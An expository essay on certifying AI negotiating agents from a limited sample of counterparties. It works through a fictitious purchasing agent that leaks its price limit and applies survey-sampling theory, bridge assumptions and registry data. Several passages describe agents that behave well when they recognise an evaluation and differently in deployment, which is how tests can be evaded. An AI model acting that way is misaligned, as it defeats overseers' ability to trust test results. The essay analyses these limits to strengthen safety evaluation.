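# When an evaluation sample of counterparties can certify an agent's behaviour across a wider population

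## What a certificate over counterparties claims

The behaviour of an agent that negotiates, trades or converses depends partly on what the other parties do, and testers can try it against only a limited number of them before deployment. A certificate over counterparties extends the test result to a wider population by stating an upper limit on how often the agent will do something unwanted with the parties it will meet, most of whom were not in the test. Judging whether that limit holds requires inference from a sample, and survey statistics, learning theory and causal inference each cover parts of the problem.

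Companies already use agents of this kind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes software from Pactum that negotiates with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters. People still negotiate for the suppliers, but Reid and colleagues regard a supplier's agent as a near-term extension of the system.

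### Terms and a running example

The *evaluated agent* is the fixed system whose behaviour the certificate covers, including its model, instructions and tools. A *counterparty* is any party, human or machine, whose behaviour affects the outcome of an interaction with the agent. The *deployment class* is the set of all counterparties the certificate has to cover. The *deployment distribution*, D, weights each counterparty by its share of the agent's interactions in deployment, so a seller who takes part in a tenth of the agent's negotiations has a weight of 0.1 however many other sellers exist.

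Testers often cannot draw from D. The *evaluation distribution*, E, is the distribution the tested counterparties came from. The *evaluation sample* consists of n counterparties, each of whom meets the agent in m separate interactions, called episodes. The *counterparty value* v(c) is the expected value, between 0 and 1, of the measured quantity when the agent meets counterparty c, averaged over the chance variation between episodes. A test only estimates v(c).

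A fictitious purchasing agent illustrates the terms. It negotiates with sellers for a company and must not reveal its price limit, the highest price the company would pay. The measured quantity is 1 if the agent reveals the limit during a negotiation and 0 otherwise, so v(c) is the probability of a leak to seller c, and a high value is bad. The company tests the agent on n = 60 sellers, in m = 50 negotiations each. Some sellers are easygoing, some bargain hard, and some probe, asking questions meant to draw out the limit.

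| Seller type | Sellers tested | Negotiations | Leaks | Leak rate | Share of test | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easygoing | 42 | 2,100 | 21 | 1% | 70% | 40% |
| Hard-bargaining | 12 | 600 | 18 | 3% | 20% | 30% |
| Probing | 6 | 300 | 45 | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| All | 60 | 3,000 | 84 | 2.8% | 100% | 100% |

The agent will meet probing sellers three times as often in use as it did in the test, so the 2.8% is not a reliable forecast of its leak rate without adjustment.

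### Three claims that need different evidence

"The agent rarely leaks" can mean several things. One is that the mean of v under D, the sum of D(c) × v(c) over all sellers in the deployment class, is low. This mean is the long-run leak rate per negotiation, and it is the natural quantity to use when harms add up, for instance when each leak costs the company roughly the same amount. To bound it, a tester needs a sample that reflects D or a way to correct for how the sample differs from D.

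Very different populations can have the same low mean. In one, the agent leaks to every seller with probability 2.8%. In another, 28 sellers in every 1,000 extract the limit every time, the other 972 never do, and the agent meets all of them equally often. The mean is 2.8% in both cases. A company that cares about each supplier relationship separately would want to distinguish them, which requires a bound on the *violation share*, the share of counterparties for which v(c) exceeds a stated threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the violation share is zero in the first population and 2.8% in the second. The share can count each seller once or weight sellers by D, and a certificate has to specify which.

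Evidence for a violation share has to come from each seller's own leak count. In the running example, a measured leak rate above 10% means six or more leaks in 50 negotiations. The totals in the table are consistent with twelve such sellers among the 60, but also with only one, if a single probing seller obtained all 45 leaks in that group. Individual counts would show how many sellers exceeded 10% in the test, but each count is a noisy measure of that seller's true leak probability. A seller with a true leak probability of exactly 10% would produce two leaks or fewer in about 11% of such tests, and eight or more in about 12%.

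A bound on the mean gives a weak bound on the violation share. If the mean is at most b, then the D-weighted share of sellers above a limit t is at most b/t, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above b. For b = 2.8% and t = 10%, the violation share could be as high as 28%. Conversely, a violation share of at most s implies a mean of at most t(1 − s) + s, which is 14.5% for s = 5% and t = 10%. Both bounds are too loose to replace measuring the quantity of interest.

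The most demanding claim is a bound on the worst counterparty, the highest v(c) anywhere in the deployment class. This bound does not depend on D, so a seller the agent meets once in ten years counts as much as one it meets daily. It is the appropriate claim when a single leak would be ruinous, or when sellers who discover a weakness will seek the agent out. One seller who reliably obtains the limit is enough to show that the worst value is high, but no number of harmless sellers can show that it is low without some assumption about how far untested sellers can differ from tested ones. A bound of b on the mean only limits v(c) to at most b/D(c). For a seller with 1% of the negotiations and b = 2.8%, that limit is 2.8, which rules out nothing because v(c) cannot exceed 1. In the example, the 45 leaks among six probing sellers mean that at least one of them obtained the limit in eight or more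 of 50 negotiations, a measured rate of at least 16%.

### What a certificate must contain

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a certificate in a way that applies to counterparties with small changes. The paper studies pipelines of several AI agents, each of which must satisfy a set of rules that software can check. Its certificate has three parts: a lower confidence bound on the probability that every agent in the pipeline complies, the assumptions behind the bound, and its scope. The scope consists of the distribution of tasks, the model versions, and the arrangement of the agents at the time of the test. The certificate covers nothing outside that scope, and the paper states explicitly that it does not transfer to a different mix of tasks or to an upgraded model.

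For counterparties it is clearer to list the confidence level separately, which gives four parts:

- a bound on a named quantity (the mean, the violation share or the worst value);
- the confidence level;
- the assumptions;
- the scope, including the deployment class and D.

The sentence "the agent leaks in 2.8% of negotiations" reports only a measured average. A certificate for the purchasing agent would state, with 95% confidence, that the agent's mean leak rate over a named class of sellers, under a stated weighting D, is at most b. It would also specify that this bound applies to a given version of the agent, in one-to-one negotiations over a given kind of purchase, provided that the listed assumptions hold.

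The confidence level describes the testing procedure. At 95% confidence, if the company repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be true. This does not mean that the agent behaves well with 95% of sellers. A certificate on the violation share contains three percentages that are easy to confuse: the limit on v(c), the share of sellers above that limit, and the confidence level.

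A *bridge assumption* links tested cases to untested ones and cannot be tested with the evaluation data alone. In the scheme of Bhardwaj and colleagues, for example, the most direct bound is valid only if somebody ran the pipeline end to end on the same tasks. Nobody can verify that from the recorded passes and failures, so their software uses a more cautious bound unless the user asserts it. Similarly, in the seller test, the table of leaks would look the same whether the company had drawn its 60 sellers at random from its purchasing records or taken the first 60 who agreed to take part.

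Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that a false assumption can make a bound valid less often as the sample grows. They simulated a lower bound on reliability that relied on an incorrect model of how failures occur together, and the measurements it used could not reveal the error. The bound was valid in 36% of runs at the smallest sample size and in 1% at the largest, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. When the model was correct, the bound was valid in 94% to 96% of runs. The result concerns pipelines, but the mechanism is general, so a large sample is no substitute for stating assumptions.

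Their notion of scope is harder to apply when the other party is a stranger. A pipeline's owner knows when one of its models changes, but a seller can replace its negotiating software without telling the buyer, whose certificate may then lapse unnoticed. Scope also depends on how the parties are arranged, so a test of one-to-one negotiations does not cover an auction in which several sellers see each other's messages.

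### Why counterparties are harder to sample than test questions

A tester with a bank of exam questions can list the bank, draw from it at random, and put identical questions to two different agents. The tester can do much less of this with counterparties. A seller's second message depends on the buyer's first, so two purchasing agents that face the same seller soon have different conversations, and v(c) depends on both the agent and the seller. A seller who gets nothing from one agent may do very well against another. Reid and colleagues add that outcomes vary even from the same starting state, so testers need repeated runs. This is why each seller in the example negotiates 50 times. Sellers may also adapt between the test and deployment.

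Many counterparties are also opaque. When the counterparty is another organisation's agent, the deploying organisation cannot inspect that agent's design, configuration or internal state. It may not know whether it is dealing with a person, since an undeclared agent can use an interface built for humans and no one can enforce disclosure. In the running example, the company may have the labels "easygoing" and "probing" for the sellers it recruited for the test, but not for those its agent meets in use. It would then have to estimate the 40/30/30 mix from conversations. Reid and colleagues also warn that a counterparty with something to hide can behave well in a test and use a strategic ability later.

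In an open market, the set of counterparties also keeps changing as new sellers arrive, and there is no list to sample from. Without a reliable identity system, a seller can misbehave and return under another name. This makes a simple count of sellers unstable, because one program under a hundred names can be counted as one counterparty or a hundred, and the violation share depends on which count is used. Weighting by D avoids this problem, since the program's share of all negotiations is the same either way.

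### Testing across organisational boundaries

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share, with testers having fewer options in each successive tier. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. It can simulate counterparties with full knowledge of their design and run the complete system in a sandbox. Under *federated governance*, several organisations operate under agreed rules, such as those of a marketplace, and no participant can see enough of the others to evaluate the whole system. In *open environments*, there is no shared authority and the set of possible counterparties is unbounded.

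For the federated case they recommend joint testing, in which participants bring their real agents into a shared environment that approximates deployment. Where no such environment exists, or where membership is open, they advise an organisation to build a range of plausible counterparties, which can include other instances of its own agent, and test against those. They consider this less valid than joint testing because the result depends strongly on the tester's assumptions about how other organisations build and configure their agents. They give no measurement to support this judgement, but the reasoning is sound. If the purchasing company wrote prompts for 60 artificial sellers, those prompts would determine how many sellers probed and how cleverly, so E would be the company's own guess about the market.

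Artificial sellers may also be less varied than one would expect from their number. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Sixty sellers built on two or three models might share most of their negotiating habits, and the test would not include any tactic that those models don't use.

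In open environments, Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile and having testers play capable adversaries. They distinguish an agent's *propensity*, its tendency to do something under deployment conditions, from its *capability* to do it, and argue that the less a deployer knows about those conditions, the more its evaluation must rely on capability. The purchasing agent's propensity is how often it leaks its limit to the sellers it actually meets, which is a claim about the mean. Adversarial testers try to find out whether any seller can extract the limit, which is much closer to the claim about the worst counterparty. A company that moves its agent from a closed supplier network to the open internet is therefore likely to need a different kind of certificate, which it can't get by taking a larger sample of the old kind.

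The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* is more sceptical of simulated encounters in general. It argues that language-model agents are sensitive to how a scenario is framed and may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. If they do, the test mismeasures v(c) even for a perfectly chosen seller. It proposes studying properties such as trustworthiness or exploitability separately, each across many tasks, which would make results less dependent on any one scenario. The sampling problem would remain, because, as the Foundation notes, an agent may show a property in one group of agents and not in another.

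## What makes a sample of counterparties representative

A test on 60 sellers supports a claim about thousands of others only if the 60 are representative of them, but statisticians have no agreed definition of "representative". William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed the word's use in four articles in 1979 and 1980. They recorded nine definitions, all of them common according to *Statistics and language*, an online chapter that reviews their work. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) lists six meanings from the 1979 articles, and the table applies those six to the purchasing agent.

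| Meaning | In the seller test | What follows for untested sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the data | The company calls its 60 sellers representative and gives no reason | Nothing |
| Absence of selective forces | A seller's way of bargaining had no effect on its chance of entering the test | The test average estimates the average of the population the sellers came from |
| Miniature of the population | 24 easygoing, 18 hard-bargaining and 18 probing sellers, the same mix as in deployment | Nothing, unless tested sellers of each type behave like untested ones |
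| Typical or ideal case | Sellers with average habits | Nothing about sellers with unusual habits |
| Coverage | At least one seller of each type | Nothing about the overall rate, unless the company also knows how common each type is |
| A sampling method described later | A random draw from the purchasing records | An estimate with a known error rate, if the company followed the method |

Two meanings of "representative", the absence of selective forces and a stated sampling method, concern how sellers came to be in the test, so they can support an inference about sellers outside it. The other meanings describe the 60 sellers themselves or the company's opinion of them.

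The miniature is the most appealing of these descriptions, but a company can't fully check that its sample is one. According to *Sample representation in the social sciences*, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær used the idea of "miniature populations" around 1900 to persuade colleagues that a sample could stand in for a full count. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a "universal representativeness ideal", a sample that matches the population's proportions on every variable at once, so that anyone could reuse it for any question. A company can only check the match on variables it has recorded, so its 60 sellers may have the right mix of types while the 18 probing sellers are much less skilled than those in the market.

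*What does it mean to be "representative"?* (2022) defines a sample as representative of a named target population if its results generalise to that population, either in estimate (the number carries over, within a margin of error) or in interpretation (the number changes but the general conclusion holds). For example, the finding that sellers who probe obtain the price limit more often than others might generalise to a new market in interpretation, even if the 15% leak rate does not carry over. A certificate states a number, so the results behind it must generalise in estimate.

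### Neyman's case for random selection

Statisticians once regarded purposive selection as an equal alternative to random selection. In 1925 the International Statistical Institute passed a resolution accepting both, as Ken Brewer recounts in a history of survey sampling. In random selection, units enter the sample by chance. In purposive selection, the investigator picks units so that the sample's averages on chosen features, called controls, match those of the population.

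Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that random sampling and purposive selection are not equivalent, and used an Italian project as his main case. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to keep a sample of the 1921 census before the authorities destroyed the original sheets. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the averages of seven control variables agreed with the national averages. The averages of other characteristics often matched poorly, and frequency distributions matched worse still, even for the seven controls.

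Neyman traced the problem to the assumption that the quantity of interest rises or falls in a straight line with the control. Matching on a control gives a reliable estimate only if this holds. He plotted average income against birth rate, one of the controls, across the Italian districts and found that the relationship was far from a straight line. He then built four small artificial populations in which the relationship was increasingly bent, and drew samples that matched each population exactly on the control. For one of these samples, the error of the Italian method was zero in the straight-line population and 2.14 in the most bent one, where the true mean was 3. The error of an estimate designed for stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and samples within each, did not change.

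A purchasing company could make the same mistake by picking 60 sellers whose average order size equals the market average. If both very small and very large sellers tend to probe, a sample of medium-sized sellers would match that average but contain few who probe.

Neyman used "representative" to describe the sampling method, not the sample. He considered a method representative if it lets the investigator state a confidence interval that is wrong no more often than a chosen limit, whatever the unknown properties of the population. Random selection can still produce a poor sample, but the investigator knows how often this will happen. A purposive sample may be excellent, but its accuracy depends on hypotheses (bridge assumptions) that only a much larger inquiry could check.

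### Conditions that link tested and untested counterparties

Known selection probabilities, exchangeability, and ignorable selection with overlap can each justify generalising from tested sellers to untested ones. Each works only if v(c) is also the same in the test and in use.

*Known selection probabilities* require a complete list of the deployment class and a random procedure that gives each seller c a known, nonzero chance π(c) of entering the test. Morris Hansen and Philip Hauser set out this requirement for survey samples in 1945, in a passage that Langer Research quotes. The company multiplies each tested seller's result v(c) by D(c)/π(c) and adds up the products. Because seller c enters the test with probability π(c), the π(c) terms cancel and its average contribution over repeated draws is D(c) × v(c). The expected total is therefore the mean of v under D. The company doesn't have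 to assume anything about how sellers of one kind resemble each other. If it does not know D(c), it can draw past negotiations at random from its records and test the sellers who took part, because a seller's chance of selection then rises with its share of the business.

This condition fails when sellers on the list refuse to take part. Suppose the company draws 100 sellers at random and 40 decline. If sellers who probe decline more often, to avoid showing their methods, their chance of entering the test is lower than the company calculated, and nobody knows by how much.

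*Exchangeability* is useful when some counterparties have not yet appeared, so no list of them exists. The tested and future sellers are exchangeable if every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The next seller is then no more likely than any of the 60 tested sellers to have the highest v(c), so the chance that its v(c) is higher than all 60 is at most 1 in 61. This bound holds however v(c) varies across sellers.

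Some sellers might enter the market after the test because they had heard that the company buys through an agent and expected to exploit the agent. Their reason for arriving would be connected with v(c), so the 1-in-61 limit would not apply to them. Comparing early and late sellers within the test might reveal a trend, but finding none would not show that sellers who arrive after the test will resemble those in it.

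With *ignorable selection*, the test can contain the wrong mix of sellers as long as the company has recorded the features that matter. Selection is ignorable given those features if, among sellers that share them, neither the chance of entering the test nor the volume of later business is related to v(c). The leak rate for each type in the test then estimates the rate for that type in deployment. Weighting the three rates by their deployment shares (40%, 30% and 30%) gives 5.8%, compared with a raw average of 2.8%. *What does it mean to be "representative"?* allows for samples like this, which become representative only after adjustment.

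The condition fails if an unrecorded feature affects both selection and leaks. For example, the six probing sellers in the test might have answered a public advertisement, while professional negotiators stayed away. The 15% leak rate for probing sellers would then be too low, and the adjustment would triple its weight. As with any bridge assumption, the test data would not reveal the error.

Adjustment also requires *overlap*, which means that every kind of counterparty met in deployment had some chance of entering the test. If the company had recruited no probing sellers, it would have no rate for them to weight. The other two types contribute 1.3 percentage points to the mean, and the probing sellers could contribute anything from 0 to 30. Neyman's stratified method similarly requires the sample to contain units from every stratum. Neyman also warned against dropping a stratum because the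 people of interest seem scarce there. In a survey of Polish workers, a large stratum in which 5% of the inhabitants were workers could contain as many workers as a smaller one with 60%, and family conditions could differ greatly between the two groups of workers. Likewise, a large group of sellers who seldom probe may account for a substantial share of all probing.

*The same v(c) in test and in use* is a separate requirement, because even a perfectly drawn seller gives a misleading result if the seller or the agent later behaves differently. *The name is not the model* reports a case in which a safety result for a model did not hold when testers reached a model of the same name by a different route, so the name alone did not identify the system that produced the behaviour. Circumstances can also differ. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) explains the psychologist Egon Brunswik's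 rule that results generalise only to the objects or circumstances an investigator has sampled. If sixty sellers all negotiate over office furniture, the evaluation has sampled sellers but not purchases, and v(c) may be higher when the same sellers negotiate over machinery.

### A sample can match the mean and miss the tail

A sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another, as *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out. The Italian census sample, for example, reproduced the averages of the controls better than their distributions.

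Suppose that the leak probability is 1% for 85% of sellers, 6% for another 10%, and 21% for the remaining 5%. The mean is 2.5%. A test sample with 42 sellers from the 1% group and 18 from the 6% group has the same mean. With a threshold of 10%, however, the violation share is 5% in the population and zero in the sample. A company could easily end up with such a sample if it had a rough estimate of the average leak rate from an earlier test and chose sellers to reproduce it.

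Random selection makes this outcome unlikely but does not exclude it. About 5% of random samples of 60 sellers from a large population would contain nobody from the 21% group. If that group made up 0.5% of sellers, about 74% of samples would miss it. *Nonparametric Definition of the Representativeness of a Sample* (1958) calculates how many random draws an investigator needs for the sample's whole distribution to come within a chosen distance of the true one with a chosen probability, whatever the true distribution is. Testers need this kind of agreement, at least around the threshold, to certify a violation share, but not to certify a mean.

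### The sampling frame and the ERC-8004 registry

A survey draws its sample from a list called the *sampling frame*. Known selection probabilities are of limited use if the frame differs from the population of interest. The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 is the standard example. *Bit by Bit* recounts that the people on the magazine's lists tended to be wealthier than other voters, because they owned telephones or cars, and were more likely to support Alf Landon for president. The magazine tried to contact everyone on its lists, so it had no sampling error in the usual sense, but its forecast was still badly wrong.

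For AI agents, the obvious sampling frame is a public registry. ERC-8004 is a protocol that lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain, so that agents from different organisations can find and assess each other. An entry can link to a file that describes the agent's services and lists its endpoints, the addresses where other programs can reach it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration on three blockchains from the protocol's launch in January 2026 until 13 May, more than 170,000.

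| Blockchain | Registered agents | With a valid file | With a valid file and a live endpoint | Owned by the top 1% of wallets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29.3% | 3% | 58.5% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 83.3% | 4% | 12.1% |
| Base | 50,985 | 26.9% | 15% | 54.9% |

These rounded percentages imply that roughly 12,000 registered agents, or 7% of the total, were reachable. A company that drew 60 entries at random would expect about four agents it could negotiate with. It would also misjudge where agents operate, since Base has 29% of the registrations but about 63% of the reachable agents. Screening out entries without a valid file would not solve the problem, because on BNB Smart Chain that step would keep 83% of the entries, most of which have no live endpoint.

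Registrations are also a poor unit for counting counterparties. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 of the agents, nearly half the total, and the largest batch contained 182. If a tester drew 60 Ethereum entries at random, about 35 would belong to the top 1% of wallets. Agents that one owner produced from a template probably behave alike, so 60 entries may contain far fewer than 60 independent examples of behaviour. Neyman raised the same concern about the Italian sample, whose units were whole districts with up to a million inhabitants. He compared an investigator who relies on a few large units to a gambler who stakes £100 on a single bet, and advised sampling many small units instead. A tester could apply this advice by drawing owners first and then one or two agents from each.

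Even a clean list of reachable agents would not reveal D, because it would not show how often each agent does business. ERC-8004 also records feedback from clients, but this is an unreliable measure of activity. Xiong and colleagues found that few feedback records relate to an interaction that anyone can verify, and they flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake accounts. Payment records are more promising, but complex routing makes it difficult to attribute payments to particular agents.

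The registry also leaves out agents that trade without registering. They have no chance of selection, however many negotiations they take part in, so overlap fails for them. If a company screened the registry for live endpoints and sampled from those, it would know its selection probabilities, but its certificate would cover only agents that were registered and reachable on the day of the draw.

### Why identical transcripts can hide different agents

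In *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, Liu describes what happens when the test doesn't cover part of deployment and no assumption makes up for it. The argument is about the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action given everything that has happened so far in an interaction. An evaluator runs a fixed procedure, sees only transcripts, and must decide whether the agent's risk in deployment is below some limit.

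Some histories may occur in deployment but be impossible in the test. In the running example, some real sellers might claim to be the buying company's auditor when none of the 60 test sellers ever would. An unsafe policy could then match a safe one on every history the evaluator can reach but reveal the price limit to anyone who makes this claim. The two policies would produce test transcripts with exactly the same probabilities. If 2% of real negotiations involve such a claim, the unsafe policy leaks the price limit in at least 2% of negotiations, which would exceed a 1% limit on leaks.

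Any rule that certifies policies from the transcripts must therefore certify both policies equally often. If the evaluator keeps the chance of certifying the unsafe policy below 5%, the chance of certifying the safe one is also below 5%. More episodes of the same test or a better analysis would not change this. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for benchmarks in general. When two systems have identical benchmark evidence but call for different deployment decisions, no statistic computed from that evidence can separate them. Separating them requires new measurements or structural assumptions.

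Liu also considers dangerous histories that are rare in the test but not impossible. If an episode reaches such a history with probability ε, a test needs a number of episodes at least proportional to 1/ε to detect the problem with any fixed probability. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly shows that, in general, deployment risk cannot be estimated reliably while the expected number of encounters with the rare condition stays bounded. When that expected number is one, for example, a test has a 37% chance of including no encounters.

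For counterparties, it matters whether ε is a rate per negotiation or per seller. If each seller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of claiming to be an auditor in any negotiation, the 3,000 negotiations in the running example have a 95% chance of including at least one such claim. If instead one seller in 1,000 always makes the claim and the others never do, the chance of seeing it depends only on the number of sellers sampled. A random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including such a seller, and running more negotiations with the same 60 would not raise that chance.

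The argument holds even if few developers would build an agent that behaves perfectly in every test and fails elsewhere. It shows that an evaluator who believes an agent is not of this kind must base that belief on something other than the transcripts. *The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses deliberately unrealistic examples to make the same point, that evaluations are useful but need supporting assumptions. An agent could also come to behave differently outside tests without anyone intending it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a toy environment in which the evaluation has visible guardrails around a lava field and deployment does not. An agent whose behaviour depends on the guardrails takes the safe path in every test but crosses the lava when they are absent.

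Liu names several kinds of bridge assumption that can block the argument. *Support expansion* extends the test to histories it could not reach before, for instance by adding sellers who claim to be auditors. This restores overlap for the histories that someone thought to add. *Structural restrictions* rule out policies that vary freely outside the test. If a separate program holds the price limit and tells the agent only whether an offer is acceptable, the agent cannot state a number it never received. This prevents only direct disclosure, since a seller could still find the limit through a series of offers. *Trusted non-behavioural evidence* comes from sources other than transcripts, such as an inspection of the agent's code. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* lists similar safeguards, including guarantees about training, methods for interpreting a model's internal workings,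 and monitoring after deployment. Monitoring can't support a certificate issued before launch, because it can reveal a failure only once it occurs.

Drawing test sellers at random from D solves much of the problem for claims about the mean. If 2% of deployed negotiations involve an auditor claim, about 2% of test negotiations will too, provided the sellers behave as they would in use. A policy can then fail undetected only on histories too rare to affect the mean much. Liu therefore accepts that behavioural tests are useful for estimating risk over a stated distribution, but objects to treating the estimate as a certificate for histories outside that distribution.

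### Representative scenarios in HAAF

In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent attempt to make tests of AI agents representative. Their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework (HAAF) treats trustworthiness as an average over the scenarios an agent will meet in deployment. They argue that benchmark scores are unreliable because benchmarks draw from a different and narrower distribution of scenarios. A scenario in HAAF combines a task, tools, a social setting and other features, so the counterparty would be one part of a scenario.

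HAAF divides scenarios into regions and estimates for each how often its scenarios arise in practice and how serious a failure would be. The tester then looks for a set of scenarios that maximises a weighted sum of four terms: coverage of the regions, emphasis on high-consequence cases, combinations of several pressures at once, and redundancy, which lowers the score. Qi and colleagues present this as a design principle, not a fixed procedure.

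Of the conditions above, selecting scenarios for coverage comes closest to meeting overlap. The selected set is likely to include every region the tester has defined, but the method does not guard against missing a kind of counterparty the tester did not think of. It also does not provide known selection probabilities, because it picks the best-scoring set and leaves every other scenario with no chance of selection. Generalising from the chosen scenarios to the rest of a region therefore requires assuming that they resemble each other, much as Gini and Galvani needed a straight-line relationship.

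The framework's weights do not remove this need. Qi and colleagues state that if each scenario's weight is proportional to its frequency in deployment, the weighted average estimates the average in deployment. This holds if the tester picks one scenario per region and that scenario fairly represents the region. It can fail if the sample already reflects deployment frequencies. Suppose 90% of real interactions are routine and 10% are hostile, and a test of 100 scenarios has the same mix. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would then give the routine scenarios almost 99% of the total weight. To avoid counting frequency twice, the tester has to divide each weight by the scenario's probability of selection, but hand-picked scenarios have no such probability.

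In their demonstration, Qi and colleagues tested 13 AI systems on 100 scenarios they had written, using simulated tools and synthetic data. They made many of the scenarios deliberately hard, with plausible cover stories for unauthorised requests, to tell modern systems apart. The median system avoided violations in only 5 of the 22 safety scenarios (23%). Because the test was designed to be demanding, this result does not mean that agents will break the rules in 77% of real interactions.

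The study has better support for a conclusion that extends beyond the systems it tested. Qi and colleagues designed two protections after examining one model's failures on 24 scenarios, then applied them unchanged to the other 13 systems. A severity-weighted failure score fell for all 13, by between 0.019 and 0.481. This is reasonable evidence that the protections help a variety of systems in this kind of environment. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend further, because both sets of scenarios used the same simulated environment, and they name real deployment logs as the next step. Sampling at random from such logs would give each past interaction a known probability of selection. Applying the result to future interactions would still require exchangeability or a similar assumption.

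## How the representativeness error is defined and bounded

A measured leak rate can differ from the rate in deployment because the test sellers came from the wrong population, or because chance affected which sellers entered the test and how their negotiations went. Testing more sellers from the same source reduces only the error due to chance. A tester needs information from outside the test to limit the error from the wrong population.

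### Splitting the total error

Let M(D) be the mean of v under the deployment distribution, M(E) the mean under the evaluation distribution, and A the average that the test measured. Adding and subtracting M(E) gives:

M(D) − A = [M(D) − M(E)] + [M(E) − A]

The *representativeness error* is M(D) − M(E), and the *sampling error* is M(E) − A. The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any agent and any sample, as long as each seller's v(c) is the same in the test and in use.

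Suppose all sellers of the same type in the running example have the same true leak probability (1%, 3% or 15%, depending on the type). Then M(E) is the raw rate calculated earlier, 2.8%, and M(D) is the reweighted rate, 5.8%. The representativeness error is the difference of 3 percentage points, almost all of it due to the probing sellers.

| Seller type | Share in D minus share in E | Leak rate | Contribution to the error |
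|---|---|---|---|
| Easygoing | −30 points | 1% | −0.3 points |
| Hard-bargaining | +10 points | 3% | +0.3 points |
| Probing | +20 points | 15% | +3.0 points |
| All | 0 | | +3.0 points |

Because the differences in share add up to zero, the general level of v does not affect the error. An agent that leaked to every seller 15% of the time would have no representativeness error under any two mixes. The error arises only when the sellers who are more common in deployment than in the evaluation tend to have higher (or lower) values of v than the rest.

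Unlike the representativeness error, the sampling error shrinks as the company samples more sellers. If the company draws its 60 sellers independently from E and negotiates with each 50 times, the standard deviation of the measured average is about 0.6 points. More negotiations with the same 60 sellers could not reduce this below about 0.5 points, because the choice of sellers would still be random. With 6,000 sellers, the standard deviation would fall to 0.06 points, but the very precise estimate of 2.8% would still be 3 points below the deployment rate of 5.8%.

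If a test contains more probing sellers than the market does, the representativeness error M(D) − M(E) is negative and the test overstates the risk. An upper limit on the leak rate remains valid, although it may be so high that a good agent fails. A tester who is unsure about D may therefore prefer a harsh mix of sellers to a realistic one, at least when the certificate only has to state an upper limit.

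### Meng's identity for a finite population

Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) derives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random. The formula is for a finite population of N equally weighted units, n of which are in the sample. For sellers, this corresponds to a deployment distribution that counts every seller once.

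The derivation takes three steps. Give each seller a label R, equal to 1 if the seller is in the test and 0 otherwise. The average of R over the population is the sampled fraction, f = n/N, and the test average is the population average of R × v divided by f. Subtracting the population mean of v leaves the covariance of R and v, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so the result is:

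sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the value v, and σ is the standard deviation of v in the population. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is negative if sellers with high leak probabilities are less likely to enter the test. The left side is the test average minus the true average, so it has the opposite sign to the representativeness error. This difference includes both parts of the total error, since a random sample can have a nonzero ρ by chance. The formula assumes that each seller's v(c) is measured accurately, so any noise from a limited number of negotiations adds further error.

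Suppose that a company tests 400 of 10,000 sellers and that ρ is 0.05. Then f is 0.04, √((1 − f)/f) is about 4.9, and the test average is wrong by 0.245 standard deviations of v. A simple random sample of 400 would typically be wrong by about 0.049 standard deviations, a fifth as much. Meng defines the *effective sample size* as the number of random draws that would give the same mean squared error, which is approximately:

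f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

In this case the effective sample size is 1/24 × 400, or about 17, so the 400 tested sellers provide as much information about the average as 17 random ones would. A standard 95% confidence interval, calculated as if the 400 were random, would extend about 0.1 standard deviations on either side of the test average and would miss the true mean.

A correlation of 0.05 is not small for a sample of this kind. Meng points out that the possible values of ρ depend on the sampled fraction. If half of the 10,000 sellers had some feature and all 400 tested sellers came from that half, the correlation between the feature and selection would be only 0.204. Under simple random sampling, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), so ρ is typically about 0.01 in a population of 10,000.

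In the running example, if 10,000 equally weighted sellers have the deployment mix and the company tests 400 with the mix 70/20/10, the 3-point error corresponds to a ρ of about −0.10. The 400 tested sellers then give an estimate about as accurate as one from four randomly chosen sellers.

#### Larger samples and larger populations

Enlarging the sample helps less than one might expect. With ρ still at 0.05, testing 4,000 of the 10,000 sellers would be only as accurate as testing about 260 drawn at random. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that a sample covering 99% of a population must be nearly right even if its selection is somewhat biased, but that people wrongly expect much of the same benefit from large samples that fall well short of 99%. The post attributes this overconfidence to error bars that cover only the sampling error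 when they should cover the total error.

For a fixed ρ, the error measured in standard errors of a random sample is √(N − 1) × ρ, so it grows with the population size N. Meng calls this the *law of large populations*. With ρ at 0.05, a sample of 400 sellers out of 100,000 would give a less accurate estimate than two sellers drawn at random.

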